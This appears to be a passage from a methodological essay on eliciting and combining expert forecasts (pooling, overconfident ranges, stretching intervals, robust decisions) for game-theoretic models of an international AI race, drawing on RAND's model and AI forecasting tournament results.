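Suppose forecasters put the probability that racing causes a catastrophe at 5 percent, with a range of 2 to 10 percent, and company staff put it at 40 percent, with a range of 25 to 60 percent. A modeller wants to use this probability in RAND's one-shot model. If first place is worth 100 units more than second and a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of beating a rival that accelerates, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the average damage from acceleration exceeds 20 units. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage to each country, that threshold corresponds to a 20 percent probability of catastrophe.

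| Method | Probability of catastrophe | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Separate run, forecasters | 5% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Separate run, company staff | 40% | Coordination game |
| Average of the probabilities | 22.5% | Coordination game |
| Average of the odds | 15.8% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Performance weights, three-quarters on forecasters | 13.8% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Envelope | 2% to 60% | Either |

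Nobody on the panel believes the value is 22.5 percent. Using that figure also puts the model on the company staff's side of the threshold, although half the panel is firmly on the other side.

Averaging odds usually means taking their geometric mean. A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, and 40 percent is odds of 2 to 3, so the combined odds are

√(1/19 × 2/3) = 0.187,

or a probability of 0.187/1.187, which is 15.8 percent. This method gives more weight to extreme answers near zero. If one expert answers exactly zero, the combined probability is zero whatever the others think.

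Taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds gives the same result whether they update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by four. The forecasters' probability becomes 17 percent and the staff's becomes 73 percent, and the average of these is 45 percent, but updating the original average of 22.5 percent gives 54 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 43 percent in either order. However, when experts divide an event into separate scenarios, only averaging the probabilities guarantees that the parts still add up to the whole. For example, IAPS's averages for five kinds of government-led project (14, 9, 4, 4 and 3 percent) sum to its overall 34 percent.

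The choice between averaging the groups' probabilities and taking the geometric mean of their odds matters only when the groups are far apart. For IAPS's 28 and 40 percent, the two methods give 34.0 and 33.7 percent. For the Forecasting Research Institute's 20 and 0.12 percent, they give 10 and 1.7 percent, a sixfold difference in the estimated risk.

Taking the median doesn't avoid the problem. If 10 people answer 5 percent and 11 answer 40 percent, the median is 40 percent, but it falls to 5 percent if one person switches from 40 to 5.

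Performance weights, such as those from Cooke's scoring, at least have a reason behind them. In this example, the forecasters might get three-quarters of the weight because they did better on calibration questions. But the organisers can only score questions that resolve soon, and trained forecasters have practised on questions of that kind. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a person's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in their forecast for 2100.

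The envelope includes every value that anyone on the panel thinks plausible, which is useful if the modeller wants to know whether a conclusion holds across all the experts' views. It has no stated probability, though. It can only widen as more experts join, and one extreme expert can set its upper bound.

Modellers should be careful about averaging the ends of ranges. Here that would give 13.5 to 35 percent, which excludes both groups' best guesses. Averaging the two groups' whole distributions would give a curve with two peaks, like the answers to CFR's survey, and a 90 percent range from just above 2 to just below 60 percent. IAPS averaged the ends of its participants' ranges to get 11 to 61 percent, although two participants had final ranges of 0 to 35 and 1 to 40 percent. It also tried three other methods, including one that averages whole distributions, and reports that none gave dramatically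 different results.

### The case for pooling

A government that has to choose one policy can't act on two different probabilities. If it thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, the correct probability to use is the average, 22.5 percent, even though neither group believes that figure. Insurers also combine estimates whenever they cover a risk their advisers disagree about.

Pooling also protects against choosing the wrong group. A common measure of a forecast's error is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If no catastrophe happens, the errors are 0.0025 for the forecasters and 0.16 for the staff, an average of 0.081, while the pooled forecast's error is 0.051. If a catastrophe does happen, the groups' average error is 0.63 and the pooled forecast's is 0.60. The pooled forecast's error is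 never larger than the expected error from picking a group at random, although one of the groups will do better than the pool.

Pooling is most useful within a group whose members have similar evidence and make different mistakes. If two company engineers estimate the same test's effect at 30 and 40 percent, they probably differ partly by chance, so an average of 35 percent is sensible. But ten experts may not provide ten independent opinions, because they may influence one another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one highly informative crux for both sides was whether their peers would change their minds.

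### The case for keeping groups apart

When groups differ because of their starting assumptions, the average depends heavily on how many people are recruited from each group. If nine company staff answer 40 percent and two forecasters answer 5 percent, the average is 34 percent. With nine forecasters and two company staff giving the same answers, the average is 11 percent. The two averages are on opposite sides of the 20 percent threshold.

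Averaging inputs can also produce a prediction that neither group's inputs would produce. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety advances at a speed of 0.8, α = 2 and β = 1, only racing can last when the hazard is below 0.2, only pacing can last when it is above 0.4, and either can last in between. If the two groups' probabilities refer to one unit of time at a constant hazard, 5 percent corresponds to a hazard of 0.05, where only racing can last, and 40 percent corresponds to 0.51, where only pacing can. Their average, 22.5 percent, corresponds to 0.25, where either can last.

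It is therefore better to run the model separately for each group and compare the results. If both groups' answers lead to the same conclusion, the modeller can report it without deciding who is right. If the conclusions differ, a policymaker who needs one figure can combine the results, such as the expected losses under each policy, using openly stated weights. In RAND's model, that would mean giving each game a 50 percent chance if the groups seem equally credible. Separate runs also keep each group's answers to different questions together, as SaferAI's method does.

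These arguments concern estimates of what is true. If the input is what a decision-maker believes, such as the perceived premium, the modeller shouldn't pool that belief with anyone else's, even if it is mistaken. The organisers should instead ask the forecasters to predict what the decision-maker believes.

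## Are the ranges experts give too narrow?

Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. On general-knowledge questions, people's 90 percent ranges typically contain the true value only 30 to 60 percent of the time. Experts answering questions in their own fields sometimes do better, but most still fall short of 90 percent. The problem is especially serious for a race model because several ranges must all contain the true values at once.

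### How often do ranges contain the truth?

Physicists work in nearly ideal conditions for an expert, with good data, precise instruments and colleagues who repeat their measurements. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, reprinted from 1986) compared the uncertainty physicists had reported for quantities such as the speed of light with later results. A later result should fall outside a 98 percent range 2 percent of the time. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, the share was 7 percent for 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets, of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent. Physicists can calculate much of their uncertainty from data, but someone estimating a first-mover premium has to rely almost entirely on judgement.

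Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for ranges and studied why those ranges missed the truth so often. The main cause was that the ranges were too narrow for what people knew, sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90 percent range of that width would contain the truth about 49 percent of the time. Inconsistent widths also contributed. If half of someone's 90 percent ranges are twice as wide as they should be and the other half are only half as wide, then, also assuming a bell curve, the wide ranges contain the truth almost every time and the narrow ones 59 percent of the time, for an average of 79 percent.

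The largest body of evidence on working experts comes from studies that used Cooke's calibration questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 of these studies, covering 516 experts on subjects from volcanoes to political violence. Only 133 of the experts, or 26 percent, had a calibration score above the usual cut-off of 0.05. That test is lenient when there are only ten questions. Ben, in the earlier example, missed the truth four times in ten and would have passed. An expert whose medians are nearly all too low will also fail, so a failure doesn't always mean the ranges were too narrow.

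Officials would probably sit on any race panel, and they are overconfident too. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. They gave probabilities rather than ranges, estimating how likely statements were to be true 63,130 times. Of the statements they considered 90 percent likely, 58 percent were true. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything.

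The officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they too readily believed that a statement was true. An official may therefore overestimate the probability that a rival will skip its safety tests. To check for this, organisers could ask half the officials for that probability and the other half for the probability that the rival *will* run its tests, then see whether the two halves' answers add up to 100 percent.

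### How much do the remedies help?

The easiest remedy is to ask for each bound separately. The philosopher Mandelkern cites an experiment in which people's 80 percent ranges contained the true value 39 percent of the time when they gave the range in one go, and 57 percent of the time when they gave each bound separately. Since both formats elicit the same range, part of the apparent overconfidence comes from the format.

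IDEA's four-step question, which ends with experts stating their own confidence, seems to help further. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tried it in three studies, in which 21, 24 and 34 experts predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80 percent ranges contained the truth 68 percent of the time. The table also shows how much wider each set of ranges would have to be to reach 80 percent, if errors follow a bell curve.

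| How people gave an 80 percent range | Contained the truth | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range at once | 39% | 2.5 times |
| Each bound separately | 57% | 1.6 times |
| Four-step question, experts only | 68% | 1.3 times |

The last row comes from different people answering different questions, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. Two of the studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared the four-step question directly with a three-point one, in which the organisers fix the confidence level. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be anywhere from close to nothing to very large.

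Haran tested a more demanding format in a doctoral dissertation. The organisers divide all the possible values into intervals, and the expert gives each interval a probability, with the total adding up to 100 percent. Ranges derived from these answers contained the truth significantly more often than ordinary 90 percent ranges or ranges from separate 5th and 95th percentiles. The format makes people consider values they would otherwise have ignored. It suits a probability, which must be between 0 and 100 percent, better than the first-mover premium, which has no upper limit. For the premium, the organisers would need an open-ended top interval, and where they start it could influence the answers.

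In Friedman's study, just two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. However, training people to be less sure will also affect those who were already cautious enough, so organisers should test the panel both before and after training.

Organisers can also ask experts how likely it is that a quantity exceeds a threshold. Soll and Klayman note that people are much less overconfident when they choose between two possible answers than when they give a range. The results of race models often depend on a threshold, so organisers can ask, for example, how likely it is that a rival's risk tolerance exceeds 20 percent. This wouldn't eliminate overconfidence, because Friedman's officials were badly overconfident about statements that were either true or false. But comparing the answer with the expert's range would at least reveal any inconsistency. For example, an expert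 whose 90 percent range stops at 15 percent shouldn't give a one in four chance that the tolerance is above 20 percent.

Pooling experts' answers also helps. Cooke and colleagues set performance weights using 80 percent of each study's calibration questions and scored the pooled answers on the rest. Performance weights had a higher combined score for calibration and informativeness than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. This is much better evidence than the older comparison, which used the same questions to set the weights and to score them. Performance weights scored higher because they were more informative, but equal weights did slightly better on calibration, which matters more to someone worried about narrow ranges. The average calibration score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. A study with ten calibration questions has only two left for this test, so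 neither score can establish that a pool was well calibrated.

### Two disputed inputs to an AI forecast

AI researchers have their own example of experts disagreeing about a model's inputs. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The following May, Epoch AI published a model of when transformative AI will arrive. Hadshar, working with the institute, put the tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's model:

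| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI in the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. On Epoch AI's range, the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of 1.6 to 4.5 each year, and on the superforecasters' range by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. (Another table in Hadshar's post gives Epoch AI's range as 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude, which would make the gap larger.) The superforecasters' ranges don't overlap with Epoch AI's on either input, and the experts' ranges overlap only on algorithmic progress, and barely. The tournament's ranges are also narrower, even though they are meant to contain the true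 value 90 percent of the time and Epoch AI's only 80 percent.

The forecasters answered different questions from the ones the table suggests, so the table alone doesn't show that they were wildly overconfident. For algorithmic progress, they forecast how much less computing power it would take to train a system on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas Epoch AI's input also covers language.

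For spending, the panels forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Nobody gave a range for growth, so Hadshar inferred yearly growth from the panels' median 5th and 95th percentiles for 2024 and 2050. This can make people look more certain than they are. Suppose someone's range is $20 million to $200 million for 2024 and $100 million to $3 billion for 2050. The lower end grows fivefold and the upper end fifteenfold. But if the 2024 figure turns out to be $60 million, their 2050 range allows anything from less than a doubling to a fiftyfold increase.

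The estimates also cover different periods. At Epoch AI's upper figure of 91 percent a year, a training run that cost $60 million in 2023 would cost more than a quadrillion dollars in 2050, many times the output of the world economy. That rate can only describe a limited period of fast growth, whereas the tournament's figures are averages over 26 years, so both could be right.

An average to 2050 can't be scored yet, but one early comparison favours Epoch AI. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that a run in 2023 had already cost $60 million. The experts' median for 2024 was $60 million. Epoch AI also had the benefit of research published after the tournament closed.

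Race modellers should worry more about a different mismatch, between the inputs participants give and their direct forecasts of the outcome. Epoch AI's model gives a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65 percent with the experts' inputs. When the organisers asked participants directly, using a definition based on world economic growth of more than 15 percent in a year, the median was 3.75 percent for the superforecasters and 16 percent for the experts. The participants may have rejected the model, or may not have worked out what their inputs implied. Organisers of a race elicitation should also ask experts for their view of the outcome, after collecting the inputs, so that they can find any such gap while the panel is still available to explain it.

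### How have forecasts about AI turned out?

The tournament's shorter questions have begun to resolve. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38. On four AI questions, the results were far better than most participants had expected:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
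|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier contest with a similar result, in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. On tests such as MATH, the scores fell in the extreme upper tail of forecasters' distributions. Superforecasters missed by the most, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

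More recent panels have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, though no single model had solved more than one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving two more problems than all earlier models combined is weak evidence that four years of progress had arrived early.

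Stronger evidence comes from a survey in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the progress that the median expert had expected by December had happened by 8 May.

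Some forecasters have done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts from 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of the group expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for two difficult tests, of machine learning research and advanced mathematics, were almost exactly right (1.1 against a result of 1.13, and 40 percent against 40.7). Their medians were 7 points too high on a software test, 13 points too low on a computer use test, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. We can't judge from these medians whether each person's range was wide enough.

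The same people forecast revenue much less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the outdated starting point the survey had given them. But revenue is closer to the value of winning than any benchmark is, and even enthusiasts underestimated it by a factor of nearly two over a single year. That is a reason to be wary of a narrow range for the first-mover premium from anyone.

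### What happens when a model needs four ranges?

If four ranges each have a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four contain it is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. If each range actually has a 60 percent chance, the chance that all four contain it falls to 0.6⁴, or 13 percent. The final column of the table shows the lowest and highest this joint chance could be under any pattern of correlation between the errors.

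| Chance that each range holds | All four hold, if independent | All four hold, with any correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 97.4% | 90% | 90–97% |
| 90% | 66% | 60–90% |
| 80% | 41% | 20–80% |
| 60% | 13% | 0–60% |

If the errors in the four ranges are independent, each range must have a 97.4 percent chance of containing the true value for a modeller to be 90 percent sure that all four do. Experts rarely achieve that even when they state 98 percent confidence, as the physicists' record shows.

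Errors in the inputs to a race model are unlikely to be independent, and correlation makes it more likely that the ranges are all right or all wrong together. Suppose each of four ranges contains the true value 60 percent of the time, and a single mistaken belief causes every miss. All four ranges are then right 60 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if the errors were independent. They are all wrong the other 40 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent.

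Errors that occur together can also push the model in the same direction. Take the earlier formula, in which a lead is worth v/(r + h), with a discount rate of 0.05. Experts put the yearly advantage at 10 and the average lead at one year, so the lead is worth 9.5. In RAND's one-shot game, where a fifth of that value has to exceed a shared damage of 5 before acceleration pays against a cautious rival, the countries are in a coordination game. Now suppose the experts have underestimated how fast AI will improve:

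- If only the advantage is really twice as large, a fifth of the value is 3.8, and the game stays the same.
- If only the lead is really twice as long, the figure is 3.6, and the game still stays the same.
- If both are true, the figure is 7.3, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

A modeller who tested one input at a time would have called the result robust. If the errors had gone in opposite directions, with twice the advantage and half the lead, the figure would have been about 2, close to the result from the experts' numbers.

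### When a whole panel makes the same mistake

An expert's range can be too narrow because of an individual mistake, such as forgetting a possibility that a colleague would have remembered. Widening the range helps, and so does pooling the panel's answers, because colleagues forget different things. Neither helps much if everyone on the panel has made the same false assumption.

The tournament's four AI questions look like a case of the second kind. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' probabilities would imply one in 500. It's far more plausible that all four forecasts were based on the same belief, that language models would soon improve more slowly.

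The reasons that teams wrote down at the time, some of which Hadshar quotes, support the same conclusion. One team thought that a shortage of data would limit models and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. Others wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million, or that the days of easy money were over. Some teams did see reasons to expect the opposite. One suggested that competition between the United States and China could drive spending up, which is the dynamic that a race model describes.

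Even the largest correction in the earlier table would not have widened these ranges enough to reach Epoch AI's. The superforecasters' range for spending growth was 6.4 to 11 percent, and making it 2.5 times as wide, as that correction does, gives about 3 to 14 percent. It would have to be 11 times as wide to reach 34 percent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and the experts' range would have to be about three times as wide. Epoch AI's figures aren't ground truth, and the two sides were describing different periods, but the arithmetic would be the same for any error of this size.

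Adding more people may not help either. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did ($4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, against an actual $7.50). Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The two groups shared a mistaken picture of each field, rather than a general pessimism about technology.

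Pooling widens a range only where experts disagree. Bazir reports on the website Aigazine that disagreement between experts accounts for 51 percent of the variance in LEAP's forecasts. If the rest is each expert's own uncertainty, a typical expert's distribution is about 70 percent as wide as the pooled one, so pooling adds a worthwhile amount of width.

Organisers are more likely to find a shared assumption if they ask about it directly. Before the second round, each expert could write down what would have to be true for the answer to fall far outside the group's ranges. The facilitator would pick the most common reply, such as "self-improvement works and the leader keeps it secret", and ask everyone for a second range that assumes it is true. This can't uncover a possibility nobody on the panel has thought of, which is a good reason to recruit a few people whom the others think are wrong.

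### Can a range be too wide?

An expert can avoid being wrong by saying that a lead will last between a day and a thousand years, but such a range is useless. An expert asked for 90% ranges can even hit that target dishonestly, by giving absurdly wide ranges for nine questions and an absurdly narrow one for the tenth. Cooke's information score penalises ranges that are too wide to be informative.

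Widening an expert's range even moderately can leave a modeller without a conclusion. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with safety advancing at a speed of 0.8, α = 2 and β = 1, both racing and pacing can last if the hazard is between 0.2 and 0.4. An expert's range of 0.25 to 0.35 lies entirely within that interval, so it implies that both can last. If the modeller makes the range 2.5 times as wide, it runs from 0.175 to 0.425, and all three conclusions are possible again. If the expert was well calibrated to begin with, the modeller has discarded good information by widening the range.

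Canadian intelligence analysts working on the Middle East were systematically *under*confident, according to an analysis of 1,514 forecasts that Friedman cites. Their forecasts came from written assessments, whereas the officials Friedman surveyed answered by intuition, so a slower and more careful process may produce more caution. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, although the crowds were biased in some areas with serious consequences.

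It is harder to say whether organisers can identify the well-calibrated experts in advance. Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts are just luck by shuffling the answers among the experts in each panel a thousand times and comparing calibration scores. The real panel's average score beat 95 percent of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would be expected to produce that result in two or three. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013) also found stable differences between individuals, among students and among professional traders and investment bankers.

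Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 ranges from Cooke's earlier studies and found significant differences between experts on the same panel, which they take as support for weighting experts differently. But Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that differences between experts matter less than differences between questions, and less than chance variation in the true values. They doubt that screening experts with calibration questions achieves much. Both findings can be correct, because some experts are better calibrated than others but ten questions are too noisy a test to identify them reliably. A panel that means to rely on its best members therefore needs many more questions.

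### Does a good short-term record carry over?

Calibration questions have to resolve soon, but the inputs of a race model concern something that has never happened. The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views deserved more trust. The correlations between participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold distinctive views about AI or anything else. With so few questions, the scores measure individual skill only roughly, which could hide a weak connection. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

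There is reason to expect a weak connection. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and people can score well on such questions by expecting little change. A race model covers the period in which one developer's AI may begin to speed up its own research, when the same habit could produce a confident wrong answer.

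Experts also lack feedback on these estimates. The machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's contest improved after seeing a year of results, but experts estimating how long the first lead in self-improving AI will last will not get a second attempt in time for it to help.

Most race inputs are also conditional, for example on one company skipping its tests. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers next have to learn how this performance declines on unusual ones. Alexander lists conditional questions first among these. Organisers can never score most of them, because only one of the conditions comes true. If both companies run their tests, nobody finds out what would have happened if one had skipped them.

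When no event will cleanly settle a question, organisers sometimes use the panel's own later opinion as the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a survey in which experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute at first reported this as a probability of rapid progress, but changed the wording after readers objected. A good score on such a question shows that experts can predict their colleagues' opinions, so a panel whose members all share the same mistake could still score very well.

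## What can a modeller do with ranges that may miss the truth?

A government might spend 10 units on a system for checking whether its rival is holding back. The system is worth 40 units in a coordination game, where it makes mutual caution possible, and nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival accelerates anyway. On average, the system is worth more than it costs if the probability of a coordination game is above 25 percent. The modeller has experts' ranges for the inputs but suspects they are too narrow, and researchers disagree about whether to turn such ranges into a probability.

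### Do decisions imply probabilities anyway?

In the Bayesian tradition, a probability expresses one person's belief, given all their evidence. A government that buys the system acts as if the probability were above 25 percent, and one that refuses acts as if it were below, even if nobody has written a number down. On this view, it is better to ask for the number openly so that others can challenge it. Morgan adds in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that such judgements can't be arbitrary, since they must obey the laws of probability. Millner, Calel and colleagues note in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty* that climate experts know their models' strengths and weaknesses and can allow for them in their estimates.

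Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, argue that the assumptions of formal decision analysis fail for the long-term future, though they accept that it is the only logically consistent way to decide when those assumptions hold. In their view, more sophisticated elicitation doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how likely the most important events are and experts consistently underestimate their chance of being surprised. They also expect each side in a policy dispute to choose the probabilities that favour what it already wants. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, calls the quest for predictions counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change.

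Lempert and colleagues look instead for robust policies, which do reasonably well across many possible futures. They measure this by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. For the checking system, the regrets are:

| | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the system | 0 | 10 |
| Don't buy it | 30 | 0 |

A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should buy, and it can work this out without knowing the probability of a coordination game. But a government following this rule would still buy if strong evidence put that probability at 5 percent, even though buying would then lose 8 units on average.

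Lempert and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by bringing probabilities back at the end. Once analysts have found a promising policy and the futures in which it fails, policymakers judge whether those futures are likely enough to justify a different choice. Both sides therefore accept that choosing a policy implies a judgement about likelihood, but they disagree about whether experts should supply many probabilities at the start or policymakers should weigh a few at the end.

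Morgan's position is closer to Lempert's than this suggests. In the 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan treats elicitation as an addition to other evidence and considers topics that no one knows enough about to make informed predictions. In the related slides, Morgan is most doubtful about questions that depend on how people and societies behave. By that test, experts can reasonably give a distribution for how many faults a set of safety tests would catch, but their distributions for a foreign leader's risk tolerance deserve much less trust.

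### Stretching the ranges

The simplest repair is to widen every range by a factor taken from the panel's calibration questions. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90 percent range should extend 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the middle. A panel whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time extends them just 0.84 standard deviations, so the factor is 1.645/0.84, or about 1.95.

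That factor is uncertain. Twelve hits in 20 questions are consistent with a true hit rate from about 36 to 81 percent, which puts the factor between 1.3 and 3.5. With 60 hits in 100, it would still be between 1.6 and 2.5. The modeller could get a more precise factor from the much larger record compiled by Cooke and colleagues, but its experts worked on subjects such as volcanic eruptions, not AI races.

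The method used to stretch a range can also determine whether it crosses a threshold. In RAND's model, when a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of beating a rival that accelerates (x = 0.3), the threshold for the shared damage is 20 percent of the first-mover premium. If the experts' range for the damage is 8 to 16 percent, extending both ends by the same amount gives 4.2 to 19.8 percent, just below the threshold. Dividing the lower end and multiplying the upper end by the same factor, which is more natural for a quantity that can't be negative, gives 5.8 to 22.2 percent, which crosses it.

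The modeller can report how far the ranges can be stretched before the conclusion changes, rather than defend a single factor. Here, the range reaches the threshold at a factor of 2.0 with the first method and 1.6 with the second. Readers can compare those factors with the calibration record.

An interviewer can sometimes get a wider range by asking for reasons. In an example by Morgan, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip and raises the maximum to 65. Nobody has a comparable memory of an AI race, so the interviewer would have to ask about leads in other technologies.

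### Using the envelope as a bound

A modeller who distrusts every individual range can test the conclusion across the envelope of all the experts' ranges. But taking the envelope of each input separately can create a disagreement that the panel doesn't have:

| | x | Shared damage, % of premium | Threshold, % of premium | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 0.4 | 8 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
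| Engineer | 0.2 | 25 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Economist's x, engineer's damage | 0.4 | 25 | 10 | Coordination game |

Each expert's numbers imply a prisoner's dilemma, and only a mix of their numbers that neither believes gives a coordination game. The modeller should therefore run the model on each expert's own combinations of inputs and then pool the conclusions. This method still tests only values that someone on the panel considered plausible.

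### Using several probabilities instead of one

Some statisticians work with a set of probabilities rather than a single one, an approach called imprecise probability. An expert might give only a range, such as 30 to 60 percent, for the probability of a coordination game. Lempert and colleagues note that this lets analysts respect the laws of probability without claiming more accuracy than they have.

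A range of 30 to 60 percent is precise enough for the government considering the checking system, because every value is above the 25 percent threshold. A range of 15 to 60 percent would leave the decision open. The system loses 4 units on average at 15 percent and gains 5 at the midpoint of 37.5 percent. The government would need another rule for choosing, such as preparing for the worst value in the range, and its decision would depend on that rule. The expert could also be overconfident about the limits of 15 and 60 percent, as with any other range.

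### Running the model outside the ranges

A modeller can also ignore the experts' bounds at first and look for the point where the conclusion fails. In the earlier example, where experts expected a one-year lead and a yearly advantage of 10, the countries were in a coordination game. If only one input changes, that conclusion holds until the advantage is 2.6 times the experts' figure or the lead is 2.9 times as long. If both change together, it fails once each is 1.6 times as large.

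Lempert and colleagues did this on a larger scale for policies on economic growth and the environment. Their most robust policy set a target for pollution but relaxed it whenever meeting it would cost more than 1 percent of national income. The policy had high regret in 51 of the 2,278 futures they sampled. They calculated that policymakers should keep the policy unless they thought each of those 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures.

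Ten times is a smaller margin than it sounds, because it means giving the 51 futures a combined probability of only about 19 percent. When Lempert and colleagues added the possibility of an unexpected technological advance, 61 of 2,264 futures had high regret, and the required odds fell to five to one, or a combined probability of about 12 percent. These percentages depend on how the researchers sampled the futures, since a wider range for a dangerous input would have produced more failures.

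If the search goes far enough, almost any policy will fail in some case, so someone still has to judge which failures are plausible. In one policy's worst case, decision-makers in poorer countries cared nothing about human health. Lempert and colleagues called this perverse, but they warned against discarding such cases too quickly because perverse things do sometimes happen.

### Asking only about the threshold

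The modeller can reverse the usual order by finding the threshold first and asking experts only which side of it the truth is on. With x = 0.3, accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, so the question is whether that gain outweighs the shared damage. Experts can answer it without seeing any symbols:

> Suppose China will not hurry its AGI programme. If the United States doesn't hurry either, each country has a 50 percent chance of reaching AGI first. By hurrying, the United States can raise its chance to 70 percent, but both countries then face extra danger from neglecting safety. What is the probability that US leaders would think the better chance of winning was worth the extra danger?

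If each expert gives a probability for the result of the comparison, they don't have to estimate the value of first place, the value of second place or the damage. They also don't have to give the ends of a range, where overconfidence does the most harm. Pooling becomes easier too. Morgan advises against ever combining experts' distributions for use in a non-linear model, such as one with a threshold. With probabilities for the result, the modeller never has to put an averaged input through the threshold.

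The question needs a numerical answer because people interpret words such as "likely" very differently. Morgan reports that the lowest probabilities members of a scientific advisory board attached to "likely" span four orders of magnitude.

The shortcut also keeps some of the model's assumptions. RAND's model assumes that both governments see the risks and benefits the same way, so one answer is enough to solve the game. If the governments may differ, organisers have to ask the experts about each. Suppose the experts say 60 percent for both, which leaves each government a 40 percent chance of holding back given some assurance about the other. The chance that both would hold back is then 40 percent if they always think alike, which makes the checking system worth buying, but only 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4) if their views are independent, which is too low to justify buying it.

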